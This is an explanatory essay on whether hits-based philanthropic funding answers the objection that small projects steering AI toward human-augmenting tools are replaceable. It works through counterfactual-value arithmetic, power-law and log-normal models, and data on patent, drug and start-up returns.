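# Hits-based funding as a reply to the replaceability of niche AI projects

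## The replaceability argument and the reply from rare successes

Hits-based funding means backing many projects that will probably fail, in the expectation that a few large successes will make up for the rest. Venture capitalists and some philanthropists work this way. In the debate about artificial intelligence (AI), the idea is also a reply to the objection that small projects meant to change the direction of AI achieve nothing, because someone else would have built the same things or because the technology will develop the same way whatever anyone builds. People who give this reply concede that the objection is true of most such projects but deny that it is true of all of them. They think the exceptions may matter enough to justify funding the whole group.

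The direction at stake is mostly a choice between augmentation tools and autonomous agents. An augmentation tool is an AI system that helps a person do a task, while an autonomous agent does the task in the person's place. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) illustrates the difference with the example of cleaning a room. A robotic arm that helps the cleaner pick up trash is an augmentation tool, and a humanoid robot that cleans the whole room with no human involvement is an autonomous agent.

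A niche steering project is a small effort outside the leading AI companies to change which kind of AI people build or use. One example is the start-up Workshop Labs. Its co-founder, Luke Drago, says in *Technocalvinism* that it is working on AI models that each learn from one person's data, follow that person's values and compete in the economy on their behalf.

### The surgeon's patients

The general form of the objection comes from career advice and isn't specific to AI. 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on how to do good through their work, gives the standard example in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)*. A surgeon performs 100 life-saving operations, but if the surgeon had turned down the job, someone else would probably have taken it and operated on the patients. So the surgeon's counterfactual value, meaning what happened minus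 what would have happened without the surgeon, is less than 100 lives.

Replaceability is the degree to which the same result would have come about anyway. It applies to software as well as to surgery. Suppose a programmer builds a writing assistant that keeps human authors in charge of their drafts, but several other teams had already half finished nearly the same assistant. Users would have had one within months without the programmer, so the programmer and whoever paid for the work changed little.

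80,000 Hours has backed away from the simple version of this argument. The argument shows that a person's true impact is less than it appears, but not how much less, and half of a large impact is still large. The job might otherwise have gone unfilled, or the person who got it may be much better at it than the next candidate, who is now free to do something useful elsewhere. The organisation apologised for having sometimes suggested that direct impact is typically close to zero, and worried that this had put people off working at high-impact organisations, including 80,000 Hours. It also objected to people using the argument to justify taking a harmful job because somebody else would do the harm anyway. In the dispute over AI, the argument is used both to belittle the work of building tools and to excuse the work of building their replacements.

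### Mechanize and the "false choice"

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil founded Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate work. In an essay published on the company's site on 6 October 2025, they consider whether to create agents that automate entire jobs or tools that only assist people, and they call this a "false choice". They think agents will come because agents are useful in ways that tools can never be. In their view, the only open question is whether to hasten the change or wait while others bring it about. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley. People can delay the water with barriers, but it will still reach the valley floor.

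Barnett and colleagues argue that the "tech tree" constrains what anyone can invent and when, because each technology depends on earlier ones (no telescope before ground lenses). Once the prerequisites exist, invention tends to follow quickly, and often more than once. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same process for smelting aluminium. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. In AI, Barnett and colleagues infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a model at the level of GPT-4 first became available around 2020, two years before OpenAI trained GPT-4. They also note that the Aztecs and the Spanish both had irrigated agriculture, street grids, currency and tax-collecting bureaucracies when Cortés landed, though they had developed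 separately for over 10,000 years.

An obvious difficulty is that people sometimes refuse a technology. Nuclear power in the United States, for instance, nearly came to an end. Barnett and colleagues answer that giving it up was easy because coal, oil and gas do the same job about as well. They think the real test is a technology without a good substitute, such as nuclear weapons, which many countries built despite international efforts to stop them. They also cite failed attempts at control, including Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century and the American restrictions on encryption in the 1990s. They accept human cloning as an apparent counterexample, but consider it a weak one because cloning would take decades or longer to give anyone a competitive advantage and has been feasible for only about one generation.

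They conclude that full automation resembles nuclear weapons rather than nuclear power stations. They agree that AI will augment human workers in the short run, because its abilities are limited, but argue that humans will become the bottleneck in the long run. A cleaner with a robotic arm still has to be in the room, whereas a factory can make a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms at once. A country that declined to adopt such machines would fall far behind those that did.

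This goes further than the surgeon example, in which a substitute does the same good the surgeon would have done. Here the argument holds even if nobody else would build the same augmentation tool. Somebody builds the agent, the agent outcompetes the tool, and the tool's benefits to its users eventually disappear. On this view, a niche steering project could be the only one of its kind and still have no lasting effect. The essay leaves some room for effects on timing, since it allows that people can delay a technology. But its authors think nobody should want to delay this one, because they expect full automation to bring great material abundance and medical cures that could extend billions of lives.

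Mechanize has a financial interest in the conclusion. The company builds simulated work settings in which AI models attempt tasks such as debugging an application and are graded on the results. AI laboratories use those grades to train their models, and Mechanize's stated long-term goal is "the automation of all valuable work in the economy". *Announcing Mechanize Inc* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) describes the market in terms of workers' total pay, which it puts at around $18 trillion a year in the United States and $60 trillion worldwide. The founders came from Epoch AI, a non-profit research group that studies the course of AI and its economic effects. Fortune reported that the move drew public anger, including an accusation of treachery from the head of the campaign group PauseAI US. The essay on inevitability ends with a job advertisement for software engineers. None of this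 makes the argument wrong, but readers should know that the people who call the outcome inevitable also sell a product that helps bring it about.

### Backing work that will probably fail

The idea of hits-based funding came to philanthropy from venture capital. Its best-known statement in philanthropy is *Hits-based giving* (Karnofsky, 2016), which set out the approach for Open Philanthropy, the grantmaking organisation that Karnofsky had co-founded and that was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Karnofsky suspected that philanthropy is a "hits business", in which a few enormous successes account for a large share of all the good done and make up for many failures. A hit is a rare project that contributes a large share of the whole portfolio's value. Open Philanthropy was therefore willing to support work that was more than 90% likely to fail, as long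 as its expected value was high enough.

Expected value is the average outcome, with each possible outcome weighted by its probability. Karnofsky explained it with two imaginary grants of $1 million each. One would certainly prevent exactly 500 premature deaths. The other has a 90% chance of accomplishing nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths, so its expected value is

0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 5,000 = 500 deaths prevented.

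He would see the two grants as equally promising. The example shows only that a high chance of failure does not count against a grant by itself. To prefer risky grants, a funder also needs some reason to think that the risky ones on offer are often better than the safe ones.

Karnofsky gave several arguments for hits-based funding, one of them historical. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for research on crop yields in poor countries that many people credit with starting the Green Revolution. According to one biographer, Katharine McCormick was the only funder of crucial early research behind the contraceptive pill. A portfolio with one such success and many similar projects that failed would probably look very good overall. Karnofsky noted that he picked these cases for the size of their effects, not for whether the effects were good. He also argued that philanthropists have an advantage in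 funding early, unproven ideas because they don't have to make a profit or justify themselves to a wide public.

Karnofsky also raised replaceability in his essay, though not by that name. He warned that a funder who backs whatever looks exciting at first glance runs a high risk of being redundant with other funders. A funder who instead picks exciting-looking projects that nobody else supports may be choosing ones that others rejected for good reasons. To address this, he recommended knowing a field deeply or having a close relationship with someone who does.

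Coefficient Giving still describes its work in these terms and illustrates it with the same two grants, but its *Hits-Based Giving* is more guarded than the 2016 essay. Staff suspect that their models and intuitions are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, and they treat this as a practical reason to favour lower-risk grants even when a riskier one looks better on paper. They also expect many of their grants to perform about as well as forecast, some to fail completely, and a few to be outsized successes.

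### Power laws against the stream

Ilija Lichkovski answered the Mechanize essay with an appeal to power laws. His reply links Karnofsky's argument to whether anyone can steer AI, a question Karnofsky was not writing about. Under a power law, each doubling in size makes a value rarer by the same factor, and the decline can be slow enough that a few very large values make up much of the total. Distributions in which very large values are common enough to matter this much are called heavy-tailed, and the power law is the standard example. *Human agency at stake*, by Lichkovski's colleague senyakk, summarizes Lichkovski's position in two theses: that a power law conditions the course of history, and that the technological tree leads to outcomes that diverge rather than converge.

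Lichkovski argues that the founders of Mechanize are wrong to treat influence as though it were spread evenly over people and moments. Most people at most times change little, so a history based on them will seem to follow a fixed course. But a few people at a few junctures change a great deal, as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did in 1983 when he judged a missile warning to be a false alarm. If there are enough such junctures, small differences add up and lead to different histories. He does not dispute that inventions depend on earlier inventions, but he denies that this determines which branches people follow and what becomes of them.

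Lichkovski doesn't discuss how to spend money, but the argument extends easily to funding. Karnofsky suspected that a few projects account for most of philanthropy's impact. If influence on technology is distributed the same way, a funder can accept that nearly all niche steering projects will leave technology's course unchanged and still fund them, because one might come at a juncture where it could change that course.

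Some people who reject Mechanize's fatalism don't accept Lichkovski's alternative. senyakk thinks automation is inevitable, but that people can still decide where, how fast and for whose benefit to deploy it. *Water Above the Ocean*, an essay by a self-described technodeterminist, similarly argues that India, Canada and the United States were all going to become independent from Britain eventually, but did so by very different routes, and that in India's case hundreds of thousands of people died. On these views, a niche steering project could matter without changing where technology ends up.

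Drago's reply, unlike Lichkovski's, does not rest on power laws. He calls Mechanize's position "technocalvinism", after John Calvin's doctrine that God has decided in advance who will be saved, and disputes it point by point. He argues that societies do not always converge, since the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but never used them for transport. He also argues that people can change the order in which technologies arrive by developing safer or more useful ones sooner than the market would (differential technological development), and cites renewable energy as a case where they did. Finally, he objects that Mechanize's thesis is unfalsifiable, because its defenders can dismiss any technology that people forgo as one that never offered a decisive advantage.

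Drago's positive case has two parts. First, few people can push the frontier of AI forward, which is why companies offer individual researchers enormous sums. Where those people choose to work therefore makes a difference. He thinks this scarcity of talent also explains the Mechanize essay, since a company that really believed its cause was inevitable would hardly need to recruit for it. Second, a technology with bad side effects creates a market for remedies, which he calls a countermarket. Workers threatened by automation, for example, will pay for tools that keep them competitive, and more customers would mean faster feedback and lower costs, as happened with solar panels. But Drago thinks the opportunity may close, because the incentive to build such tools is strongest while ordinary people still have wages to spend. He grants that steering technology this way is hard and takes a lot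 of capital, and he does not guarantee that it will work.

Drago also has a commercial interest, though his favors the opposite conclusion from Mechanize's. Workshop Labs builds the kind of technology he says the world needs, and he writes that success would open up "one of the largest markets in history". His essay was a guest post for the Cosmos Institute, which runs fellowships and funds quick prototypes for people who want to build AI that helps humans flourish.

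### The argument in premises

The reply to replaceability combines ideas from three writers, none of whom states it in full. Lichkovski describes how influence is distributed, Drago gives some reasons why a tool might alter what comes after it, and Karnofsky provides the attitude to failure. The combined argument is as follows.

1. Influence on technology is heavy-tailed: a few projects account for much of the total effect that all such projects have.
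2. Some hits are not replaceable. Without the project, or without its funder, the same result would not have come about, or would have come too late or in a form that mattered much less.
3. A funder can hold enough of the right bets to have a reasonable chance that a hit of this kind is among them.
4. Harm does not cancel the gain, whether it comes from hits that turn out badly or from better efforts that the funded projects push aside.

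Funding many niche steering projects can have high expected value, even though most of them will fail or do work that someone else would have done anyway.

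## What replaceability subtracts and what a heavy tail can restore

This argument depends mostly on the claim that some hits are not replaceable. To test that claim, a funder has to compare the world with a project to the world without it. People often conflate three questions in that comparison: whether another funder would have paid for the project, whether another team would have done the work, and whether the outcome would have come about anyway.

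### Funder, team and outcome

Suppose a foundation is deciding whether to pay for a writing assistant that keeps human authors in charge of their drafts. It puts the probability that no other funder would step in at 0.5. If the team went without money, the foundation thinks there is a 0.6 probability that no other team would build a similar assistant. And if nobody built one, there is a 0.3 probability that authors would lose control of their drafts for want of it. Otherwise the assistant would make no difference, either because authors would keep control anyway (publishers might insist on it) or because autonomous agents would take over the writing whatever tools existed. The grant matters only if all three conditions hold, so the foundation multiplies:

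0.5 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.09.

Gross value is the total value of a project's result, including any value that would have arisen without the project. The counterfactual share is counterfactual value divided by gross value, and here it is 9%.

These numbers are made up, but none is extreme, and their product is still small. Even if a founder truthfully says that nobody else would fund the project, that answers only the question about funders. With the foundation's other two estimates unchanged, the share would be 0.6 × 0.3, or 18%.

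The probabilities can be multiplied only if each one assumes that the previous conditions are met. Whatever puts off other funders may also keep rival teams from getting funded. If the foundation learns that nobody else would pay for this assistant, it should probably also raise the probability it assigns to nobody else building one. Raising that probability from 0.6 to 0.9 increases the share from 9% to 13.5%.

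Coefficient Giving argues that high-risk opportunities are "structurally neglected", because an idea with strong evidence, expert agreement and obvious appeal probably has funding already. One of its examples is David Baker's protein-design laboratory at the University of Washington, which it began supporting in 2017. Baker was already a leader in his field, but his plan to use machine learning, then unproven for this purpose, had struggled to attract sustained funding from the usual sources. That is a reason to think other funders would not have paid for the work, but it is much weaker evidence about whether another laboratory would have built similar tools a little later.

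The founders of Mechanize and their critics disagree mostly about the outcome. If an augmentation tool has a 1% chance of changing the outcome, the counterfactual share cannot exceed 1%, however unusual the funder and the team are.

### Earlier or different

Treating each question as a yes or no is a simplification, because often a substitute would have come later or in a somewhat different form. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022) gives the light bulb as an example of progress that plausibly "washed out", since someone else would probably have invented it soon after Edison. On this account, Edison's counterfactual value is the value of having electric light a little sooner.

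For the writing assistant, much depends on which case applies. Suppose its users gain $2 million a year from it for ten years, for a gross value of $20 million.

- **Full substitution.** Another team would have released an equally good assistant on the same day. The counterfactual value is zero.
- **Delay.** The other team would have released it 18 months later. The counterfactual value is the yearly benefit times the years gained, $2 million × 1.5 = $3 million, or 15% of the gross value.
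- **A lasting difference.** The other team would have released its assistant on the same day, but with a design that gave authors less control and was worth only $1.8 million a year. The counterfactual value is $0.2 million × 10 = $2 million, or 10%.

Over ten years of use, the head start is worth more than the better design. Over fifty years, the head start would still be worth $3 million, but the better design would be worth $10 million. A short head start can be valuable when the yearly benefit is large, but its value does not increase the longer people use the assistant.

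The same logic applies to a job that nobody else is available to do. According to *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values*, a person's counterfactual impact in such a job roughly equals their tangible impact until the employer could have recruited someone else. After that, only the difference between the two people's impact counts.

*Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* applies a similar method to the whole future. It plots how well things go for humanity at each moment and measures an action's value as the area between the original curve and the altered one. Under full substitution the two curves coincide. If the only difference is a delay in one technology, the gap between them closes when the substitute arrives, but a lasting difference keeps it open. The paper adds that early actions may change which long-term equilibrium society reaches, if more than one is possible.

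A delay can also make a lasting difference. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* discusses AI systems that would play a "Socratic" role, helping people reach better moral decisions themselves. Speeding up moral progress in this way might make no difference in the long run, as with the light bulb. But the *Survey* points out that such tools could have long-term effects if they came before people made irreversible decisions, for instance about global norms or institutions. Similarly, a writing assistant that arrives 18 months early could have a lasting effect if publishers were about to sign twenty-year contracts with the makers of autonomous writing agents. Without such a deadline, the only benefit is the extra 18 months of use.

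The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* that whether speeding up progress is good depends crucially on whether it also brings forward the end of humanity. Since so little is known about that, he suggests either studying the connection or advancing some kinds of progress relative to others, which would change "where we are going, rather than just how soon we get there". A similar problem can arise with a single tool. If the writing assistant arrives 18 months early, but its success also makes the agent that replaces it arrive 18 months early, authors have the assistant for no longer than they otherwise would have. A funder who counts only the earlier start will credit the project with $3 million that it did not add.

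### Why simple subtraction takes away too much

Every correction so far has made the project look less valuable, but some make it look more valuable. Koehler, Todd and colleagues (2020), in *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs*, discuss these at length for jobs, and most also apply to grants. Todd, then chief executive of 80,000 Hours, divides a person's actual impact by their tangible impact and calls the result the "replaceability factor", which is the same as the counterfactual share. If the surgeon's 100 operations save only 10 additional lives, the factor is 10%.

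Todd thinks an estimate of this factor has to account for four things. One is diminishing returns, which usually lower it. The United Kingdom already has around 100,000 doctors, by his figure, so one more will treat patients with less urgent needs than average. In a small start-up, though, an extra person may let everyone specialise, which can increase returns. The other three are how employers and other workers react to a newcomer, how much better the newcomer is than their pay would suggest, and what the displaced person does next.

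Todd says it wouldn't be crazy for the top candidate to have twice the impact of the next one. If so, replaceability takes away at most half of the top candidate's impact, even if the employer would certainly have hired the other person. Likewise, if a foundation chooses one team to build the writing assistant and the rival team would have built something half as useful, half of the value remains.

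The reactions of employers and workers need a little economics. 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* asks how many extra jobs of some type come into being when one more person offers to do that type of work. In a competitive market the newcomer pushes wages down very slightly. Employers then hire a few more people, and some existing workers leave for other fields. With one newcomer, the expected number of extra jobs lies between zero and one:

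extra jobs = response of hiring ÷ (response of hiring + response of other workers),

where each response is the size of the reaction to a small change in wages. If the two are equal, the newcomer adds half a job. If hiring reacts twice as strongly, the newcomer adds two thirds of one.

The half a job in the essay is an expected value, so one applicant among thousands can add it without any employer noticing them. Suppose the newcomer lowers the market wage from $15.01 to $15.00, and there is a 0.5 probability that some employer will hire one more person at the lower wage. Then the expected increase is 0.5 jobs, even though half the time nothing happens.

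Few estimates of these responses exist for particular industries, so the essay offers only rough guesses. An entrant adds close to zero jobs in a profession with a fixed number of places, such as barristers in the United Kingdom. In banking and consultancy, where people can easily move elsewhere, the figure is probably below 0.5. In charities it is perhaps between 0.5 and 1. It is close to 1 for very specialised posts, where employers hire anyone good enough and still cannot fill their vacancies.

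The guess about charities draws on AI researcher Paul Christiano's point that people choose jobs partly for the good they expect to do. If someone joins a charity and wages fall a little, colleagues who care about the cause mostly stay. 80,000 Hours infers that more of the newcomer's labour adds to the total than it would in a bank. The simple replaceability argument assumes that the total number of jobs is fixed.

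Grants have no wage, but funders can react to one another similarly. If a foundation pays for the writing assistant and another funder supports the next augmentation tool on its list instead, the field gains nearly a whole project. If the other funder leaves the field, the gain is smaller. If an accelerator fills its ten places every year, paying for one more applicant adds no project.

The most important effect of a decision may be the money or person it frees. Todd notes that being replaceable and freeing up somebody else balance each other out. Someone who takes a job nobody else would have taken can claim all of its impact, while someone who takes a job another person would certainly have taken frees that person for other good work. Without this balance, he says in the conversation with Koehler and colleagues, talented people could never achieve anything because someone would always be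 replacing them, and that is clearly not how the world works.

This can be added to the earlier calculation. The foundation thought there was a 0.5 probability that another funder would have paid for the writing assistant. Suppose that funder would now spend the money on a project 80% as valuable. The foundation's first number then rises from 0.5 to

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9.

If the other project is just as replaceable in the remaining respects, the counterfactual share of the grant rises from 9% to about 16% (0.9 × 0.6 × 0.3), so the simple method left out almost half of the grant's effect.

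This credit has limits. Koehler asked Todd to imagine a world with only a hundred opportunities for great work. Whoever takes the last one displaces someone who then has nothing comparable to do. Todd agreed that this could happen, though he said the displaced person could still earn money and donate some of it. Among funders, the credit depends heavily on who is displaced. A charity that wants more augmentation tools will probably look for another one to fund. A venture capital firm may put the same money into a company that builds autonomous agents, in which case the 0.8 could be zero or even negative. Freed money also does not change the stream. If no augmentation tool can last, it does not help for the displaced funder to support a second one.

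Todd's rough guess is that the reactions of employers and workers cut impact by half on average, which Koehler called "suspiciously convenient". Todd also thinks a correction of about 50% is small compared with the other uncertainties in choosing a career, so people should pay more attention to how good the organisation is and how well they fit the job. That seems sensible for someone comparing two careers, but it is less reassuring for a hits-based funder, who needs to know how replaceability differs between a portfolio's ordinary successes and its few enormous ones.

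### One hit in a hundred projects

All of this fits into one formula. For each possible outcome of a project, take its probability, its gross value and the counterfactual share that would survive in that case, multiply the three, and add up the results:

expected counterfactual value = Σ (probability × gross value × counterfactual share).

A heavy tail concerns only the first two terms. Whether influence on technology is heavy-tailed is an empirical question, but even if it is, we can't infer anything about the third term, because a thousand people could each be about to make the same enormously valuable discovery.

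Suppose a funder makes 100 grants of equal size. Ninety produce nothing of value, nine are worth 10 units each, and one is worth 1,000. The gross total is 1,090 units, or 10.9 per grant, and the single hit accounts for 92% of it. A safe grant of the same size would yield 2 units of counterfactual value. Before any discount for replaceability, the risky portfolio looks more than five times as good.

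| What the nine smaller successes keep | What the hit keeps | Total counterfactual value | Mean per grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1,090 | 10.9 |
| 20% | 20% | 218 | 2.18 |
| 80% | 1% | 82 | 0.82 |
| 1% | 80% | 800.9 | about 8.0 |

If every success in the portfolio keeps 20% of its value, the portfolio barely beats the safe grant. If the smaller successes keep 80% and the hit keeps 1%, the portfolio does less than half as well as the safe grant. If those shares are swapped, it does four times as well.

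Averages are misleading here. In the portfolio that loses, the ten successful projects have an average counterfactual share of 72%, so a reviewer checking each one would find that most had made a real difference. In the portfolio that does best, the average share is about 9%, and nine out of ten successes were almost entirely replaceable. Someone who multiplied the mean gross value by the average share would get 7.9 for the first and 0.97 for the second, and would choose the losing portfolio. This calculation fails because it treats value and replaceability as unrelated, but the result depends on how replaceable the most valuable project is.

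To match the safe grant, the portfolio needs a total counterfactual value of 200. If the nine smaller successes keep all their value, they contribute 90, so the hit must contribute 110, or 11% of its value. If they keep none, the hit must keep 20%. So however much the smaller successes keep, the portfolio is worth less than the safe grant if the hit keeps less than 11% of its value, and more if it keeps over 20%. The writing assistant's original share of 9% would be too low, but the 16% that allowed for freed money might be enough.

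The comparison is fair only if the funder has discounted the safe grant too. Coefficient Giving's point about neglect applies here, since other funders are most likely to support well-proven work with wide appeal. If the safe grant's 2 units were a gross figure, and another funder would have paid for half of such grants, its discounted value would be 1 unit. A portfolio with a uniform share of 20% would then beat it comfortably, but the one whose hit keeps only 1% would still fall short.

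### When larger successes are easier to replace

Real projects don't come in three sizes, so it helps to repeat the exercise with a continuous distribution. This too is an illustration and not an estimate. Suppose gross value follows a power law with a minimum of 1 and a tail index α of 1.1. The tail index says how fast large values become rare, and a smaller index means a heavier tail. The probability that a project's gross value V exceeds some number v is then

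P(V > v) = v^(−α) = v^(−1.1).

About one project in 160 exceeds 100. The mean is α ÷ (α − 1) = 1.1 ÷ 0.1 = 11, close to the mean gross value in the example with 100 grants. In the long run, the top 1% of projects supply about two thirds of all the value, which makes hits-based funding attractive.

Now suppose that larger successes are easier to replace. A valuable opportunity may attract more rivals, as when Hall and Héroult both found a cheap way to make aluminium. Let the counterfactual share fall as gross value to the power −0.5. A project worth 1 keeps all of its value, one worth 100 keeps 10%, and one worth 10,000 keeps 1%. The counterfactual value W of a project is then

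W = V × V^(−0.5) = V^0.5.

W exceeds a number w whenever V exceeds w², so

P(W > w) = (w²)^(−1.1) = w^(−2.2).

This is another power law, but its tail index has doubled to 2.2. The mean drops from 11 to 2.2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.83, which is slightly worse than the safe grant. Only about one project in 25,000 now has a counterfactual value above 100, and the top 1% of projects supply about 8% of the total instead of two thirds. Larger successes still add more than smaller ones, since a project worth 10,000 gross adds 100 and one worth 100 adds 10, but they are now too rare to make up for the failures.

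Under these assumptions, the average counterfactual share is 69% if every project counts equally, but only 17% if projects are weighted by value. A funder who looked at typical projects would therefore see little sign that the more valuable ones tend to be more replaceable.

The result also does not need replaceability to rise steeply. Let the counterfactual share fall as V to the power −b, where b measures how much easier large successes are to replace. With α at 1.1, the mean counterfactual value is

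1.1 ÷ (0.1 + b).

When b is zero, the mean is 11. When b is 0.1, a tenfold increase in gross value lowers the share by only about a fifth, but the mean halves to 5.5. At b = 0.45, the portfolio matches a safe grant worth 2. The mean falls sharply at first because, with a tail this heavy, much of it comes from extremely large values, where even a mild discount compounds over many factors of ten. The heavy tail therefore makes the expected value both high and sensitive to small errors about who else would have succeeded.

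If replaceability instead reduces every project to 20% of its value, the mean falls to 2.2 but the tail index stays at 1.1, so the largest successes still dominate. Someone who defends hits-based funding can therefore accept a great deal of replaceability, as long as it is not concentrated among the hits.

Research on hiring gives one reason to think a heavy tail might itself make hits harder to replace. In 80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019), Robert Wiblin drew applicants at random in a spreadsheet and measured the gap between the best and the second best. When ability followed a normal distribution, the gap shrank as more people applied and levelled out at around 0.3 standard deviations. With a log-normal distribution, which has a long upper tail, the gap usually grew. More applicants meant more people who might be nearly as good as the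 best one, but also a better chance that the best one was exceptional.

The pattern depends on how wide the distribution is. With a narrower log-normal distribution, Wiblin found that the gap stayed constant. The pattern also applies mainly to the very top candidates. With his original settings, the gap between the tenth and eleventh candidates was only a twentieth of the gap between the first two, which may be why an organisation hiring ten people at once told him its candidates looked much alike.

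The gap between the best candidate and the runner-up can grow without the counterfactual share growing, because the best candidate's own value grows too. Under a power law, the runner-up is worth, on average, α ÷ (α + 1) of the best candidate, however large the pool. With α at 1.1 that is 52%, so the best candidate keeps about 48% of its value even if the runner-up is ready to step in. A hit that kept 48% of its value would pass either threshold in the example with 100 grants.

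Whether this supports the funder's case depends on where the heavy tail comes from. If a few teams are far better than all the others, losing the best team is a real loss, and the hiring model can be used to estimate roughly how large. If the teams are much alike but a few opportunities are far more valuable than the rest, the first competent team to arrive gets the value, and the next would have gotten nearly as much. Hall and Héroult look more like the second case, at least for the smelting process. A list of past successes ranked by gross value does not separate the two cases, because an extraordinary team and an ordinary team with an extraordinary opportunity can produce the same gross value.

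Wiblin was very unsure that his analysis holds. He didn't know which jobs have a heavy-tailed distribution of performance, and he noted that applicants may be more alike than the population they come from, since the worst don't apply and the best look for more senior jobs. He also tried adding errors to the employer's judgement, so that an applicant's apparent productivity typically ranged from 0.4 to 2.2 times the true figure. 80,000 Hours reports in an update to the article that this seemed to reduce the advantages of a wide search and of keeping the top candidate. Funders can make the same kind of error, and one who picks the wrong team from a heavy-tailed pool does not get the 48%.

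## Whether influence on technology is heavy-tailed

So far the heavy tail has been an assumption. Lichkovski asserts that power laws govern historical outcomes, but he supports this with examples rather than measurements. Economists have measured a related quantity, the earnings of inventions and start-ups, and found that a small minority of these ventures earn most of the money. It is much less clear that influence over the direction of technology follows the same pattern.

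### Power laws and log-normal distributions

Two distributions could describe results like these. Under a power law with the tail index of 1.1 from the earlier example, projects become about 13 times rarer with each tenfold increase in value, whether from 10 to 100 or from 10,000 to 100,000.

In a log-normal distribution, the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve. Log-normal distributions tend to arise when many independent percentage changes multiply, for instance when a company's value rises or falls by a random percentage every month. Very large values are still common, but each further tenfold increase in value reduces their frequency by a larger factor. For example, if the median is 1 and the natural logarithm has a standard deviation of 2, values above 100 are 12 times rarer than values above 10, values above 1,000 are 39 times rarer than values above 100, and values above 10,000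 are 134 times rarer than values above 1,000.

Log-normal and power-law distributions can both be extremely unequal. In this log-normal example, the top tenth of projects hold 76% of the total value, so a funder who only wants to know whether a few projects dominate may not care which distribution is correct. The difference matters for the average, because a log-normal distribution always has a finite mean, about 7.4 here, while a power law with a tail index of 1 or less does not.

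If project values follow a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1 and tail exponent α, the largest of n projects is typically worth around n^(1/α). When α is 2/3, the largest of 100 projects is worth about 1,000, and the largest of 10,000 is worth about a million. That one project adds about 10 to the average in the first case and 100 in the second. Because the average keeps growing with the number of projects, the average of a past portfolio can't be used to estimate the value of the next project.

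### Patents and drugs

Scherer, Harhoff and Kukies (2000), in *Uncertainty and the size distribution of rewards from innovation*, compared eight datasets. Two contain survey and interview estimates of the value of inventions whose German patents were filed in 1977 and renewed until they expired in 1995. Others cover university royalties, venture capital investments made between 1969 and 1988, shares of technology companies that went public in the mid-1980s, and the lifetime profits from new drugs sold in the United States, as estimated by the economists Henry Grabowski and John Vernon. The tail indices below come from roughly the most valuable quarter of each sample.

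| What the sample covers | Number | Share of value in the top tenth | Tail index |
|---|---|---|---|
| German inventions | 772 | 88% | 0.87 |
| American inventions patented in Germany | 222 | 81–85% | 0.43 |
| Harvard patent licences | 118 | 84% | 0.71 |
| Patent licences at six universities, by year | 350–466 | 91.5–93% | 0.61–0.65 |
| Start-ups (Venture Economics) | 383 | 62% | 0.97 |
| Start-ups (Horsley Keogh) | 670 | 59% | 0.90 |
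| Newly listed technology companies | 110 | 62% | 0.82 |
| New drugs, 1970s | 98 | 55% | 1.22 |
| New drugs, 1980–84 | 66 | 48% | 1.36 |

In every sample, a small group holds about half the value or more. Scherer and Harhoff (2000), in *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, concluded that nobody should condemn a technology programme merely because many of its projects fail, and that even a large portfolio stays volatile when outcomes are this skewed.

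Scherer and colleagues found that a log-normal, which has a finite mean, fits best in most cases, although the indices below 1, taken literally, would imply that most of these distributions have no mean. A power law is a straight line on a plot with logarithmic scales, but their data curve downwards. Scherer had already judged royalties, drug profits and start-up returns closer to log-normal in *The Size Distribution of Profits from Innovation* (1996). Sornette reports in *Nurturing Breakthroughs* (2007) that Harhoff and Scherer strongly rejected a power law for the whole of a sample of about 800 valuable patents.

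The curve doesn't quite settle the matter. When Scherer and colleagues simulated a pure power law in which neighbouring patents could raise or lower one another's value, the line bent there too. Silverberg and Verspagen (2004), in *The size distribution of innovations revisited*, used statistical methods designed for extreme values. They agree that the distributions look log-normal overall but argue that the tails are fatter, with an index of about 0.7 for financial returns. So the dispute is mainly about the very largest successes, which are few in every sample.

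The question is hard to settle from the drug data. The physicist Didier Sornette puts the tail index for Grabowski and Vernon's drugs near 2/3, partly from unpublished work, whereas Scherer and colleagues get 1.22 and 1.36. A rough check favours the higher figures. With an index of 2/3, value falls with rank k roughly as k^(−1.5), and the top ten of 98 drugs would take about 83% of the profits. Their actual share was 55%. But the estimates of 1.22 and 1.36 rest on only the 23 and 17 most profitable drugs, respectively. *Economic returns of research*, by Sornette and the economist Daniel Zajdenweber, puts the relative error of such an index at about 25% for 20 data points, so the true figure for the 1970s drugs could easily lie on either side of 1. Grabowski and Vernon also applied the same profit margin to every drug. If bestsellers had higher margins, as Scherer and colleagues think plausible,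 the real distribution is more skewed than the estimates imply.

Estimates of patent value also depend heavily on method. *Apportioning value in patent portfolio license and sale agreements* reports earlier estimates by the economist Ariel Pakes, in which the top tenth of patents held 69% of the value in France, 56% in the United Kingdom and 47% in Germany. The paper describes the German sample as patents granted from applications between 1952 and 1972, which would include many that lapsed early. Including nearly worthless patents should raise the top tenth's share, yet Germany's 47% is far below the 88% in the table. The gap probably comes more from how researchers estimated the values than from which patents they chose.

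### Returns on start-ups

The best recent evidence on investment comes from Norway, where the tax authorities record every share transaction in private companies. *Are Some Angels Better than Others?* (Karlsen, Kisseleva and colleagues, 2024) uses these records to study angel investors, private individuals who put money into young companies they did not found. The data run from 2003 to 2018 and include failures, which surveys of investors often miss. More than a third of completed investments were a total loss, and only about a quarter returned more than the investor had put in. The average investment returned about twice the money put in, while the top 1% returned at least fifty times. If every investment is weighted equally, the top 1% supplied at least a quarter of all the money returned.

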